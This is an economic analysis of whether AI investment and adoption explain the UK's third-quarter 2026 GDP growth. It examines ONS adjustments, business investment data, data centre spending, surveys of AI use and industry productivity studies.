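The ONS added a balancing adjustment of £1 billion to third-quarter GFCF, equal to about two fifths of the £2.4 billion rise in investment. If the second-quarter figure included no similar adjustment, GFCF would have grown by about 1.0% without the third-quarter one, instead of 1.7%. If the second-quarter figure also included £1 billion, the adjustment had almost no effect on growth. The ONS's November table of balancing adjustments does not show whether it did, because the table covers only the third quarter. Earlier quarters were not open to revision.

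The ONS also did not say whether it added the £1,000 million to business or government investment, or to which type of asset. If it added the full amount to business investment and made no similar addition in the second quarter, business investment would have fallen by about 1% without it.

The alignment adjustment was larger. The figures below are in real terms, so the third-quarter adjustment is slightly smaller than the cash figure of £2.5 billion given earlier.

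| £ million, price changes removed | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in inventories before adjustments | 3,994 | −3,414 | −2,043 |
| Balancing adjustment | −750 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment adjustment | −2,823 | −689 | 2,353 |
| Published change in inventories | 421 | −4,103 | 310 |

Without the adjustment, firms' stocks fell by £2,043 million in the third quarter, mainly because wholesalers held less. The published figure, which includes the adjustment, was a small increase.

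The effect on growth depends on the change in the adjustment between the two quarters, from minus £689 million to plus £2,353 million. This increase of £3,042 million is about 0.4% of GDP. Without it, the spending approach would have shown growth of about 0.3% in the third quarter instead of 0.7%. Without the £1,000 million in GFCF as well, growth would have been only about 0.1%, again assuming no similar adjustment in the second quarter.

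The ONS also raised its alignment adjustment to company profits, which are part of the income measure of GDP, from £333 million in the second quarter to £2,905 million in the third. So before adjustment, the income and expenditure measures both gave weaker growth than the output measure.

The gap may have arisen because the spending and income data were incomplete. Firms report large projects late, part of the export data is a forecast, and the ONS is still waiting for reliable profit figures. In that case, the missing items could include some AI investment or AI exports. The estimate of output growth may instead have been too high, because software firms or their customers now spend a larger share of their output on inputs than the ONS assumes. Both problems could exist at once, and a gap in one quarter is not enough to show that the ONS is wrong to give priority to output.

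The business investment figure contains another allowance, for large purchases that firms have not yet reported. The ONS's *Business investment in the UK* (2026) puts this "bias adjustment" at £2.8 billion for the third quarter. The main investment survey goes to 24,500 businesses with at least 20 employees, and 62.6% of the forms had come back in time. For the second quarter, the ONS first added £2.6 billion, then removed it in September, when the response rate had reached 78.1% and the late purchases were in the data.

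The 0.4% growth rate therefore compares a second quarter based on fuller returns with a third quarter that includes a £2.8 billion estimate for purchases reported late. That estimate is about nine times the measured rise in business investment. Business investment will have fallen by about 0.7% if the late purchases come to £2.0 billion, and risen by about 2% if they come to £4.0 billion. Firms tend to report large projects such as data centres late, so an AI building boom would be easy to miss in a first estimate. The ONS has recently revised quarterly growth in business investment by an average of 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the 0.4% growth it reported for the third quarter.

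### How much AI investment could have added

According to the published figures, business investment added about 0.04 percentage points to GDP growth in the third quarter, down from about 0.18 in the second. Even if AI accounted for the entire increase in business investment, that would be only about 6% of the 0.7% growth, before subtracting imported equipment. The quarter's spending data therefore provide very little direct evidence that AI investment drove growth.

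AI investment could have grown quickly even though total business investment rose by a reported 0.4%. For example, if AI made up 5% of business investment and grew by 20% in the quarter, while all other business investment fell by 0.6%, the total would still rise by 0.4%. AI investment would then have added 0.10 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports.

There is some evidence that investment has been uneven. Stuart Morrison of the British Chambers of Commerce, quoted by Xinhua, described "an emerging two-speed economy" in which a few larger firms and sectors were investing while most smaller firms had stopped. He did not attribute this to AI, but the largest AI projects would fit his description.

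Spending on one group of assets can also rise quickly without much effect on the total. In the third quarter of 2025, investment in ICT equipment and other machinery grew by 10.1%, or nearly £2 billion, according to the MTA, and reached 27.6% of business investment. Total business investment grew by about 1% in the same quarter, on a later estimate, so firms must have spent less on other assets.

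AI investment would have had to rise by a similar amount to supply even a tenth of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026. GDP rose by about £5 billion, so a tenth is £0.5 billion. If 31% of AI spending stayed in Britain, as in the data centre example, firms would have had to increase their AI spending by about £1.6 billion in three months. Their total investment rose by only £0.3 billion, so they would have had to cut other investment by £1.3 billion, or about 2%. This could have happened, but the ONS reported nothing to suggest it did.

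The case for a contribution from AI investment is stronger in the second quarter, when business investment grew by 1.8%. Buildings and structures contributed most to that growth, with smaller contributions from computers and other machinery, and from intellectual property products such as software.

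## What detailed investment records from 2019 to 2026 show

The ONS's quarterly investment figures put servers in the same category as ovens, and data centres in the same category as schools. Its annual figures divide investment by industry as well as by asset, so they give a better idea of how much AI investment there could have been. The annual figures end in December 2025, so they cover the build-up to the third quarter of 2026 but not the quarter itself.

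### Allas's analysis of 620 types of investment

In *AI and growth*, the economist Tera Allas (2026) used the annual figures to test whether AI explains the UK's recent recovery in investment. Adjusted for inflation, business investment grew by 3.7% a year in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.5% a year in the two years before. The recovery was not yet a boom, as total investment averaged 18.8% of GDP over the latest two years, about the same as the 18.6% of 2014 to 2019.

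The annual data cover 62 groups of industries and 10 types of asset, which makes 620 cells. Each cell is one industry group's spending on one type of asset, such as farms' spending on software. Allas labelled each cell "probably", "possibly" or "unlikely" to be AI-related, or put it in a separate group for dwellings.

One cell contains the computer hardware bought by firms in computer programming, consultancy and data services. Allas labelled all of this industry's hardware, software and research "probably" AI-related. The cell includes both a cloud company's AI servers and its accountants' laptops. Another cell contains the software bought by retailers. Allas labelled all software outside the computing industry "possibly" AI-related, because the data do not distinguish a supermarket's AI system for predicting demand from a new payroll program.

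Vehicles, films, mineral exploration and cultivated assets such as orchards went into the "unlikely" group whichever industry bought them. So did telecoms equipment, other machinery and non-residential buildings, unless the buyer was a computing firm. Buildings owned by computing firms counted as "possibly" AI-related because they may be data centres. They were the fastest-growing part of that group.

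| Group | Growth a year, 2019 to 2022 | Growth a year, 2022 to 2025 | Share of non-housing investment, 2025 | Share of the increase, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably AI-related | 1.7% | 13.7% | 2.6% | 13% |
| Possibly AI-related | 4.2% | 6.4% | about 25% | 67% |
| Unlikely to be AI-related | – | 0.6% | about 72% | about 20% |

The three figures marked "about" follow from Allas's other results. Suppose non-housing investment was £100 in 2025. The "probably" group was then £2.60, up from £1.77 three years earlier. If that 83p increase was 13% of the total increase, non-housing investment rose by about £6.40. The "possibly" group accounted for two thirds of this, or about £4.30. It grew by 6.4% a year, so to add that much in three years it must have reached about £25 in 2025.

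AI's share of the increase therefore depends mostly on how much of the growth in the "possibly" group is counted as AI. The table below varies that proportion and counts all the growth in the "probably" group as AI.

| Part of the "possibly" group's growth that was AI | AI's share of the whole increase in non-housing investment |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| A quarter | 30% |
| Half | 46% |
| All | 80% |

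The true figure could be outside this range. It would be below 13% if computing firms were mainly buying ordinary equipment and software. It could be above 80% if some AI investment is in the "unlikely" group. For example, Allas's rules would put a data centre building owned by a property company in that group.

A comparison with earlier growth narrows the range a little. Firms were already buying more software every year before generative AI became popular in late 2022, and both groups would have supplied a large part of the later increase even if they had kept growing at their 2019 to 2022 rates. Their faster growth after 2022 accounts for about 35% of the total increase, with 12% from the "probably" group and 24% from the "possibly" group (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). However, the earlier period includes the pandemic, when investment may have been unusually weak,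 so some of this faster growth could be a recovery unrelated to AI. AI spending could also have replaced other software spending, in which case the 35% would miss some of it.

Allas concluded that it would be premature to call AI a major driver of the recovery in total investment. She described this as a judgement call and accepted that other commentators may have private or newer data. Her conclusion seems right for the period she studied. AI-related investment probably grew fast, but the part most clearly connected to AI was too small to explain most of the recovery.

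Even if all the spending in the "probably" and "possibly" groups was on AI, AI investment would have added less than 0.1 percentage points a quarter to GDP growth on average between 2022 and 2025, before subtracting imports. Total investment was 18.8% of GDP, so the "probably" group was at most about 0.5% of GDP in 2025. Its growth of 13.7% a year adds about 0.06 points to annual GDP growth, or less than 0.02 points in an average quarter. The "possibly" group adds about 0.07 points a quarter. To add much more than 0.1 points in the third quarter of 2026, AI investment would have had to grow far faster than it did in those years.

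### Computer hardware and weapons in the second quarter of 2026

Investment in equipment was strong in the first half of 2026, which the annual data do not cover. Bruce reported in August that spending on plant and machinery across the economy reached £22.1 billion in the second quarter. An ONS spokesperson attributed this to ICT equipment, particularly computer hardware, and to government spending on weapons systems. Andrew Wishart of Berenberg took the "big step up" in ICT investment as a sign that firms were building the computing power needed to run AI, and thought this had boosted business investment.

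The £22.1 billion was just below a record from early 2022, when the timing of tax breaks caused a one-off surge. So spending on equipment can reach this level without an AI boom.

Businesses probably did most of the spending. The MTA's *uk business investment 1st quarter 2026* put ICT equipment and other machinery at 26.8% of business investment in the first quarter, the highest share since early 2023. (The MTA had earlier given 27.6% for the third quarter of 2025, so if both statements were correct, the ONS must have revised that figure down.) If the share was the same in the second quarter, businesses spent about £19 billion of the £22.1 billion total, leaving roughly £3 billion for government, including weapons. But growth reflects the change in spending from one quarter to the next, and an extra £1 billion of weapons would raise the total by the same amount as an extra £1 billion of servers.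 Bruce's report gives no figure for either.

There is better evidence that firms themselves bought more computers. The ONS's quarterly survey of businesses' capital spending, which excludes government weapons purchases, also showed a strong increase in spending on computer hardware. This supports Wishart's view that computing raised business investment, but the survey did not show that the computers were for AI, and some firms may have been replacing old office machines.

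Wishart was commenting on the first estimate, which put growth in business investment at 1.7%. The September revision to 1.8% came mainly from buildings and structures, according to Financial News. In the revised figures, buildings contributed more than computers, though Wishart may still be right about the direction of the effect. The new buildings could include data centres, which would support his argument, or they could be warehouses and offices. Investment did not keep growing at that pace in the third quarter.

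The same revision lowered the ONS's estimate of central government investment. If weapons were part of that change, the £22.1 billion may have been too high.

### The ONS estimates of digital infrastructure

In August 2026, the ONS published research on investment in digital infrastructure, which includes broadband cables and mobile phone masts as well as data centres. The ONS's usual measure counts only telecoms companies' spending on structures such as cables and masts. The research's expanded measure adds companies whose main business is data processing, web hosting or web portals. It also adds part of both industries' spending on buildings, computer hardware, telecoms equipment and software.

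The ONS chose these proportions after consulting people in the field and expects to revise them. All the investment was already in the national accounts, and the expanded measure only counts more of it as infrastructure. The ONS described the estimates as research and warned against using them for policy decisions.

City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* reports several totals from this research, not all of which measure the same thing. The table shows what each total measures and adds related ONS figures.

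| Amount | Year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| £6.3 billion | 2019 | Expanded measure of digital infrastructure |
| £11.6 billion | 2024 | Expanded measure |
| £11.2 billion | 2025 | Expanded measure |
| £5.6 billion | 2025 | Buildings, structures and transfer costs, one part of the £11.2 billion |
| £3.8 billion | 2025 | Software and databases, another part of the £11.2 billion |
| £3.6 billion | 2025 | The ONS's usual, narrower measure |

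The 2019 figure comes from City AM. It fits the ONS's statements that investment was 51% higher in 2023 than in 2019 and rose by another £2.0 billion in 2024. City AM also reported that the £5.6 billion part had grown by about 94% since the start of the pandemic, but the ONS gave 83.8%. In the same article, the ONS reported a rise of almost 95% for software and databases between 2021 and 2025.

The near-doubling in the headline is an 84% increase from 2019 to 2024. It includes inflation because the ONS has not yet removed price changes from these estimates. The total fell by £0.5 billion, or 4%, in 2025, which the ONS ranked as the third-highest year since 1997. Only 2024 was higher among the years from 2019 onwards, so the other higher year must have been before 2019, well before the current AI boom.

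Much of the growth up to 2024 probably came from broadband. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated that telecoms companies invested £6.8 billion in their fixed networks in 2024 and spent 77% of it, about £5.2 billion, on full-fibre connections. Government grants for telecoms investment rose from £0.2 billion in 2023 to £0.7 billion in 2024, which the ONS linked to Project Gigabit, a national broadband programme. The expanded total includes the grant-funded projects, and the extra grants equalled about a quarter of its increase in 2024.

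Spending on computer hardware grew by 54.6% in 2025, faster than any other asset, to its highest level since 2006. The ONS thought this probably reflected the expansion of data centres for cloud computing and AI. Hardware spending came to only £0.7 billion, about 6% of the total. It rose by roughly £0.25 billion, while investment in everything else fell by about £0.7 billion.

These numbers leave out a lot of spending on AI. They omit cooling systems, server racks and power equipment, and the expanded measure excludes computer programming companies, some of which run large data centres. Trade figures, which cover every buyer, show a much larger increase. The ONS's *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026) reports that imports of computers and communication equipment rose by £4.7 billion between 2024 and 2025. AI servers could account for a good part of this rise, but the figure also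 includes phones and laptops, and imports do not add to GDP.

### Data centres under construction

The ONS cannot give a total for data centre investment because it assigns spending to the asset owner's industry. Suppose a property company builds a data centre and rents space to a bank, which installs its own servers. The building counts as real estate investment and the servers as investment by a financial company, so neither appears under data processing. If the bank leases the servers instead, they may count as the leasing company's investment. The new industry classification will not solve this problem because it will still classify each business by its main activity.

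The available estimates of spending on new data centres therefore come from Barbour ABI, a company that tracks construction projects. According to Reuters' *UK data centre spend to soar to £10 billion a year*, Barbour ABI put spending at £1.75 billion in 2024 and forecast £2.38 billion for 2025 and £10 billion a year by 2029. The £1.75 billion is the 2024 figure, although the ONS's August article describes it as the current annual total.

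Barbour ABI has since counted 171 projects, though many have not begun. The count includes projects that started in the past year and those expected to start in the next five. Companies can cancel or delay plans, especially when they have to wait for planning permission or an electricity grid connection.

Government estimates suggest that growth in data centres has been gradual so far. Britain had 221 data centres in 2020 and 239 in 2024, excluding those that organisations run only for themselves. Their electricity use rose faster, by 41%, to about 2% of the electricity taken from the grid. The consultancy Oxford Economics expects planned developments to more than double the country's computing capacity by 2030.

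Even the forecast boom would not add much to GDP growth in a single quarter. If spending rises steadily from £2.4 billion in 2025 to £10 billion in 2029, it will increase by about £1.9 billion a year. That is about 0.06% of GDP, or less than 0.02% a quarter, before subtracting imported materials. A few large projects starting together could add more for a while. Barbour ABI's figures may leave out most of the servers, which can cost more than the building but are mainly imported.

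Data centre construction is also hard to identify in the figures for a particular quarter. The ONS includes it in new private industrial building, together with factories and warehouses. The ONS records construction output when the work takes place, but investment when the owner pays. If builders did the work in August and the owner paid in October, the project would raise output in the third quarter and investment in the fourth.

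Better records would solve some of these problems, but they still would not show why firms spent the money. A cloud company might buy a server for AI and later use it to store payroll files, or buy it for ordinary storage and later run AI on it because customers want that. If a company cancels a £50 million warehouse and spends £50 million on an AI data centre instead, all the spending is on AI but total investment has not changed. To work out whether AI raised investment, economists would have to ask firms what they would have built otherwise.

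## What surveys of businesses show

By June 2026, about 35% of UK businesses with at least 10 employees were using some form of AI, but only one in ten of those firms used it extensively. Surveys provide information that investment records lack, because researchers can ask firms about AI directly. However, most surveys record whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends on it, so they are better evidence of AI use than of AI investment.

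### How many firms use AI

The most detailed figures come from the Business Insights and Conditions Survey, a voluntary survey that the ONS runs every fortnight. In July 2026 the ONS published an article on the answers about AI from the wave of 15 to 28 June, just before the third quarter began. The article reports 38,637 responding businesses and a response rate of 26.7%. The ONS probably contacted 38,637 businesses and received about 10,300 replies, since the figures as reported would mean it had contacted about 145,000. The survey leaves out banks and insurers, energy companies, farms and public services.

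The ONS gives firms a list of technologies rather than a definition of AI, and counts a firm as a user if it reports at least one. Among businesses with 10 or more employees, 18% used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Creating images and other visual content was also common (16%), followed by machine learning to process data (12%) or images (6%). Robotics and other AI technologies were each used by 2%.

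| Group of businesses | Share using AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 employees | 28% |
| 10 or more employees | 35% |
| 250 or more employees | 49% |
| Information and communication | 58% |
| Construction | 13% |

In September 2023, the share for businesses with 10 or more employees was 12%, so it has risen by about two percentage points a quarter. The increase since the end of 2025 has been gradual too. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) put the share of all businesses at 25% in late December. Most businesses have fewer than 10 employees, so the June figure for all businesses must have been close to that group's 28%, which means it rose by three or four points in six months. For businesses with at least 250 employees, the share rose from 44% to 49%.

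The December bulletin, as reproduced in Caithness Business' *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), also reported that 15% of businesses planned to adopt AI within three months, the highest proportion so far. The actual rise in adoption was much smaller. Either many firms dropped or delayed their plans, or the 15% included firms that already used AI and planned to add more.

### Why other surveys give different answers

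In other surveys, the share of firms using AI ranges from about a fifth to about 70%. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), the share doubled from 16% to 32% in a year, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC), a network of local business groups, found in a survey with the technology company Atos that 54% of firms were actively using AI, up from 35% in 2025, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026).

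The highest figure comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the UK, the United States, Germany and Australia, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The lowest figures come from a survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses, described in SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
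| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives, UK firms only | At least one AI technology | 71% |
| BCC and Atos | Firms, about 94% small or medium-sized | Actively using AI | 54% |
| ONS | Businesses with 10 or more employees | At least one technology on a list | 35% |
| SME Web | Micro and small businesses | Regular use | 21% |
| SME Web | Micro and small businesses | AI embedded in daily work across the business | 6% |

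The wording of the questions explains part of the spread. A shopkeeper who once used a chatbot to help write a job advert could truthfully report using AI, but not using it regularly. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as AI. Some accountants, for example, may regard software that sorts invoices automatically as ordinary bookkeeping. Listing specific technologies reduces this problem, but it can also bring in older tools, such as factory cameras that use machine learning to spot faulty parts.

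Business surveys can miss some AI use because the person who fills in the form may not know whether colleagues use it. In a separate ONS survey, 55% of employed and self-employed people said they used AI for work or education, compared with the 35% of businesses that reported using it. Some of those people were studying, but others were probably using AI at work without their employer counting it.

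Self-selection probably matters more in the BCC and Atos survey, which was specifically about AI, because firms with something to say about AI have more reason to answer. The ONS asks about AI alongside prices, staffing and trade, so interest in AI should have less effect on whether a firm responds, but nearly three quarters of the businesses it contacted still did not reply. Weighting the answers can correct for a shortage of builders or large firms, but not for a shortage of firms with no interest in AI.

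### How much firms use and spend

Businesses using AI in the ONS survey reported an average of 1.6 AI technologies in June 2026, up from 1.4 in September 2023. The number in use per 100 businesses rose from about 17 to 56, mostly because more firms had started using AI. The ONS took the small rise in the average per firm as a sign that AI had not yet transformed most of the firms using it.

That measure can miss a large change within one technology. A firm that used a chatbot to draft emails in 2023 and now has AI agents writing its software would report one technology both times. The ONS acknowledged that the measure is imperfect and added new questions in June. Among businesses with at least 10 employees that used AI, 10% reported using it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size. The proportion was 17% among AI users with fewer than 10 employees and 9% among those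 with 250 or more, although the largest firms were the most likely to be unsure. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues regularly used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

The share of firms using AI is an even weaker guide to spending. Suppose that 35 out of 100 firms use AI, and that 34 of them pay £500 a year for a subscription while the other spends £5 million on its own system. If ten more firms buy the subscription, the share of users rises from 35% to 45%, but total spending rises by only 0.1%. If the firm with its own system doubles its spending instead, total spending almost doubles and the share stays at 35%.

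Many firms use AI without paying for it. According to the ONS, free software was the most common way of adopting AI in manufacturing, wholesale and retail, hospitality, and administrative and support services. Firms in information and communication, professional services and construction were more likely to buy software or ready-made services. If AI helped administrative and support firms lead third-quarter growth, much of that help may have come from AI they did not pay for.

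### The Decision Maker Panel on productivity and jobs

The Bank of England regularly surveys chief financial officers at small, medium and large firms through its Decision Maker Panel, which received 2,142 responses in November 2025 (*Monthly Decision Maker Panel data*, 2025). A year later, the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave the panel's estimate that AI had raised productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years. The Bank took this to mean that AI had added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024.

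Spread evenly, that is only 0.03 to 0.05 points a quarter. Panel members reported almost no effect on employment, so most of the gain should have appeared as extra output. AI use would then account for less than a tenth of the 0.7% growth in the third quarter. The effect could have been larger by the summer of 2026, because far more firms were using AI than in 2023. The panel expected AI to add about 0.9 points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, about half of it from faster output growth and half from slower employment growth. Even at that rate, AI use would add only about 0.11 points to quarterly GDP growth.

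These figures are executives' estimates, and a finance director cannot observe how productive the firm would have been without AI. In the four-country survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. If the same was true of the UK panel, its average gain of 0.5% would mean an average gain of about 5% at the remaining tenth of firms. A few large overestimates could therefore raise the panel's average considerably.

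The evidence on jobs is more consistent. In the panel results the Bank published in January 2026, most firms reported that AI had not materially affected their number of employees. Among businesses that told the ONS they used AI to improve their operations, 63% reported no change in headcount, 6% a reduction and 1% an increase. In the BCC and Atos survey, 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI reported that it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year.

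The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, quoted by City AM, cited the Bank and ONS results on headcount in arguing that there was "little evidence" of AI making workers produce more per hour. But stable headcount does not rule that out, because a firm can use AI to produce more with the same staff. The Bank's Agents, regional staff who talk to businesses, reported that AI was making firms less likely to recruit or to replace workers who leave, but not much more likely to dismiss workers.

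In BCC research published in December 2026, firms also reported saving staff time, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). Saved time raises GDP only if someone uses it to produce more. If an estate agent writes property descriptions in half the time but sells the same number of houses, the firm's output has not changed.

The Bank relied on industry data and its Agents, rather than on the panel, for information about AI investment. The Agents reported that AI-related spending had helped drive the recent growth in business investment. The Bank also noted strong investment by utilities and by information and communication firms, whose investment was probably partly in AI.

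### The "two-speed economy"

Stuart Morrison of the BCC was drawing on the group's regular survey of firms when he described "an emerging two-speed economy" in November. Only 17% of firms planned to invest more, according to EconoTimes, which cited the *Independent*. That was the same share as three months earlier and the lowest since the pandemic. The previous quarter's survey covered 4,744 firms, according to *Firms 'taxed out of existence' as investment appetite falls to lowest level* (Young, 2026), which linked the weak result to tax rises and higher costs. Small firms may therefore have held back for reasons unrelated to AI.

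Reports of the survey differ on how weak investment was. Xinhua reported Morrison's warning that the vast majority of smaller firms were halting investment, while EconoTimes reported that investment was flat at most of them. A firm with flat investment is still investing at the same rate as before.

Small firms can make up most of a count of businesses even when large firms do most of the spending. In an invented economy, 990 small firms invest £10,000 each in a quarter and 10 large firms invest £4 million each, for a total of £49.9 million. If one large firm invests an extra £200,000 and the other 999 firms report no change, total investment rises by 0.4%, the same as the rise in official business investment in the third quarter.

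The BCC's results are therefore consistent with the official investment figures, but they do not show that large firms were investing more. Morrison's claim that such investment was driving growth better fits the first half of 2026, when business investment grew by nearly 5%. In the third quarter, business investment contributed only about 0.04 percentage points to GDP growth.

Alpesh Paleja, deputy chief economist at another business group, the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), told Xinhua that activity was more subdued outside professional services and the information and communication sector.

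| Part of the economy | Approximate share of output | Approximate contribution to GDP growth (points) | Growth, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication, and professional services | 15.5% | 0.28 | 1.8% |
| Administrative and support services | 5.0% | 0.21 | 4.1% |
| Everything else | 79.5% | 0.21 | 0.3% |

Paleja's description is mostly right, but it leaves out administrative and support services, which grew faster than either of the industries he named. The four fifths of the economy outside these three industries grew by only about 0.3%. This supports the idea that growth was uneven, but AI is not the only possible cause, since much of the growth in administrative services came from leasing.

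The Bank of England combines surveys from the BCC, the CBI and others with reports from its Agents to estimate GDP growth. This survey-based estimate was 0.2% for the third quarter, far below the official 0.7%. Many business surveys record whether a firm's activity rose or fell, but not by how much, so they can miss very fast growth at a few firms. The survey-based estimate is also close to the 0.3% growth outside the three strongest subsectors, which suggests it may describe the typical firm quite well. But the gap could also mean the ONS's first estimate was too high, and the surveys alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

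## What studies of productivity by industry show

Studies of UK industries find that the businesses that make AI have added more to productivity growth since 2023 than they did in the 2010s. The studies do not clearly show that using AI made businesses more productive, and none of them covers the third quarter of 2026. They are still a useful check on the surveys, because they compare measured output with hours worked instead of relying on executives' opinions.

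### How AI use can raise GDP

A firm can raise UK GDP by using AI that nobody in the UK built or sold. Suppose an accountancy firm prepares 1,000 tax returns in a quarter, and a free American chatbot cuts the staff time for each from five hours to four. The effect on GDP depends on how the firm uses the time it saves.

| What the firm does | Tax returns | Hours worked | Returns per hour | Effect on GDP |
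|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.20 | |
| Takes on more clients | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0.25 | Rises |
| Cuts staff hours | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 | None, unless the staff find other work |
| Lets staff spend longer on other tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.20 | None |

Cutting hours therefore raises labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, without raising GDP. For the whole economy, the relationship is roughly

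growth in GDP = growth in hours worked + growth in output per hour.

The ONS estimates that output per hour rose by 1.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.5% over the year. Output rose by about 0.7% in the quarter, so hours worked must have fallen by about 0.6%. Higher productivity therefore accounts for more than all of the quarter's growth, but these figures do not show why productivity rose. Quarterly figures are also erratic. Output per hour grew by only 0.2% in the second quarter, and the ONS advises users to look at longer trends.

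### How economists divide productivity growth among industries

National productivity can rise because workers produce more within their industries, or because work moves from less productive industries to more productive ones. To calculate the part that comes from within an industry, economists multiply the industry's earlier share of output by the growth in its output per hour. They calculate its contribution to GDP growth similarly, but use the growth in its total output.

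In this invented economy, there are only two industries and prices do not change.

| | Consultancy | Cleaning | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours, first year | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of hours, second year | 51% | 49% | 100% |
| Output per hour, first year | £40.00 | £20.00 | £30.00 |
| Output per hour, second year | £42.40 | £20.00 | £31.42 |

Output per hour grows by 4.7% overall. Consultancy produces two thirds of output in the first year and its productivity grows by 6%, so it contributes 4.0 percentage points. The other 0.7 points come from hours moving from cleaning to consultancy.

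Researchers disagree about how to divide the 0.7 points between cleaning and consultancy. *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook* (Pittaway and Hunsaker, 2026) compares each industry's productivity with the national average. Cleaning is below average, so its loss of hours counts as a gain of 0.3 points. *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?* (Aubrey, 2026) gives cleaning a loss of 0.7 points, because it produces less than before, and gives consultancy a larger gain than the first method does. Both methods give the same total.

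In Aubrey's analysis, manufacturing subtracted 1.2 percentage points from productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, although the ONS's breakdown shows a positive contribution. The difference comes from manufacturing's falling share of workers and does not mean that factory workers became less productive. Productivity growth within each industry is more relevant to AI use, since faster work should appear there.

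### The dispute over hours worked

Economists agree on the output figures but have disagreed about how many hours people worked. For many years the ONS relied on the Labour Force Survey, which asks people how long they worked in a particular week. Aubrey compared the survey with an estimate based on payroll tax records. From 2019 to the first quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 3.5% on the survey measure and by 5.5% on the payroll measure.

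The payroll measure corrected the number of workers but not their average hours. Tax records don't show how long people work, so the ONS multiplied the number of workers by average hours from the same survey, as *The boom in the denominator* (Du, 2026) explains. In November 2026 the ONS began estimating hours by taking people's usual hours, checking them against a survey of employers, and then adjusting for holidays, sickness and other absences.

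| Growth in output per hour | Labour Force Survey | Payroll records | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to first quarter of 2026 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | −0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | – | 8.8% |

The survey and payroll figures for the year to the second quarter come from the August ONS (2026) release. The November figures also include revisions to GDP, so the change in method does not explain the whole difference between the columns.

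*Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) reports that, under the new method, productivity grew by 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019, instead of the 0.7% in the old figures. Studies that look for an AI effect often use the 2010s as their baseline for normal growth. If growth in that decade was faster than the old figures showed, recent growth looks less unusual.

The ONS does not plan to publish industry figures on the new basis until March 2027, so most of the studies below use hours from the old survey. That survey also began to reach more working people after January 2024, which made employment appear to grow faster than it did and productivity slower. This could hide a real gain from AI, so the errors do not all bias the results in the same direction.

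### Growth in the industries that make AI

The study that gives most support to an AI effect is Batten's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, which appeared in August 2026 on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. It compared average productivity growth in 2023–25 with growth in 2010–19. Batten expected AI to follow the pattern of computers in the United States, where productivity rose first in the industries that made the technology and later in those that used it most.

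Computer programming and consultancy contributed 0.10 percentage points a year to national productivity growth in 2023–25, up from 0.01 points in 2010–19. Information services, which include data centres and cloud computing, added 0.06 points a year in 2023–25, after reducing productivity growth in 2010–19. Batten took this as a sign that AI might already be raising productivity in the industries that produce it.

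The increase in computer programming's contribution is tenfold largely because the starting figure, 0.01 points a year, was so close to zero. With rounding, that figure could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true increase could be sixfold or twentyfold. The new hours figures could change the multiple more. They raise national productivity growth in the 2010s by 0.6 points a year, and if computer programming receives its proportionate share, its earlier contribution would rise to about 0.03 points. Adding the same 0.02 points to the later figure would make the increase fourfold. The difference of 0.09 points a year is more informative than the multiple, and equals only about 0.02 points a quarter.

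The timing also makes AI an incomplete explanation. Few British firms were using AI in 2023, and the rapid growth in computer programming output began only in late 2025. The average for 2023–25 therefore includes a long period when AI sales were probably small and leaves out most of the recent boom.

Aubrey's analysis for the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge, published in June 2026, also found the largest gain in information and communication. That industry, finance and professional services together added two percentage points to productivity growth between 2019 and 2025. These totals exclude the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, which the ONS counts as output although nobody works to produce it. This rent had added 0.5 points to growth since 2019.

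Within information and communication, telecoms and information services grew fastest. At least part of the growth in telecoms came from a change to the price index that the ONS uses to convert phone and broadband companies' revenue into real output. Since 2022, the index has treated most of a customer's monthly charge as payment for data. Customers use far more data than before but pay little more, so the price per unit has fallen quickly. The index fell by 21% between 2019 and the time of Aubrey's analysis, so the measured real output of a telecoms company with unchanged revenue would have risen by 27% (1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.27).

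This is a reasonable way to measure telecoms, because customers receive more for their money. But the extra output includes people watching videos on their phones and would exist without AI, so Batten left telecoms out of the comparison of AI-producing industries. With telecoms included, information and communication contributed more to productivity growth in 2010–19 than in 2023–25.

Aubrey thought data centres could explain the growth in information services, and concluded that AI's effects were starting to show. Britain is Europe's largest data centre market, and about 80% of its capacity is in London. But two of the examples opened too late to explain much of the growth since 2019. Google's data centre at Waltham Cross opened in 2025, and one run by the AI cloud company Nebius began operating that November.

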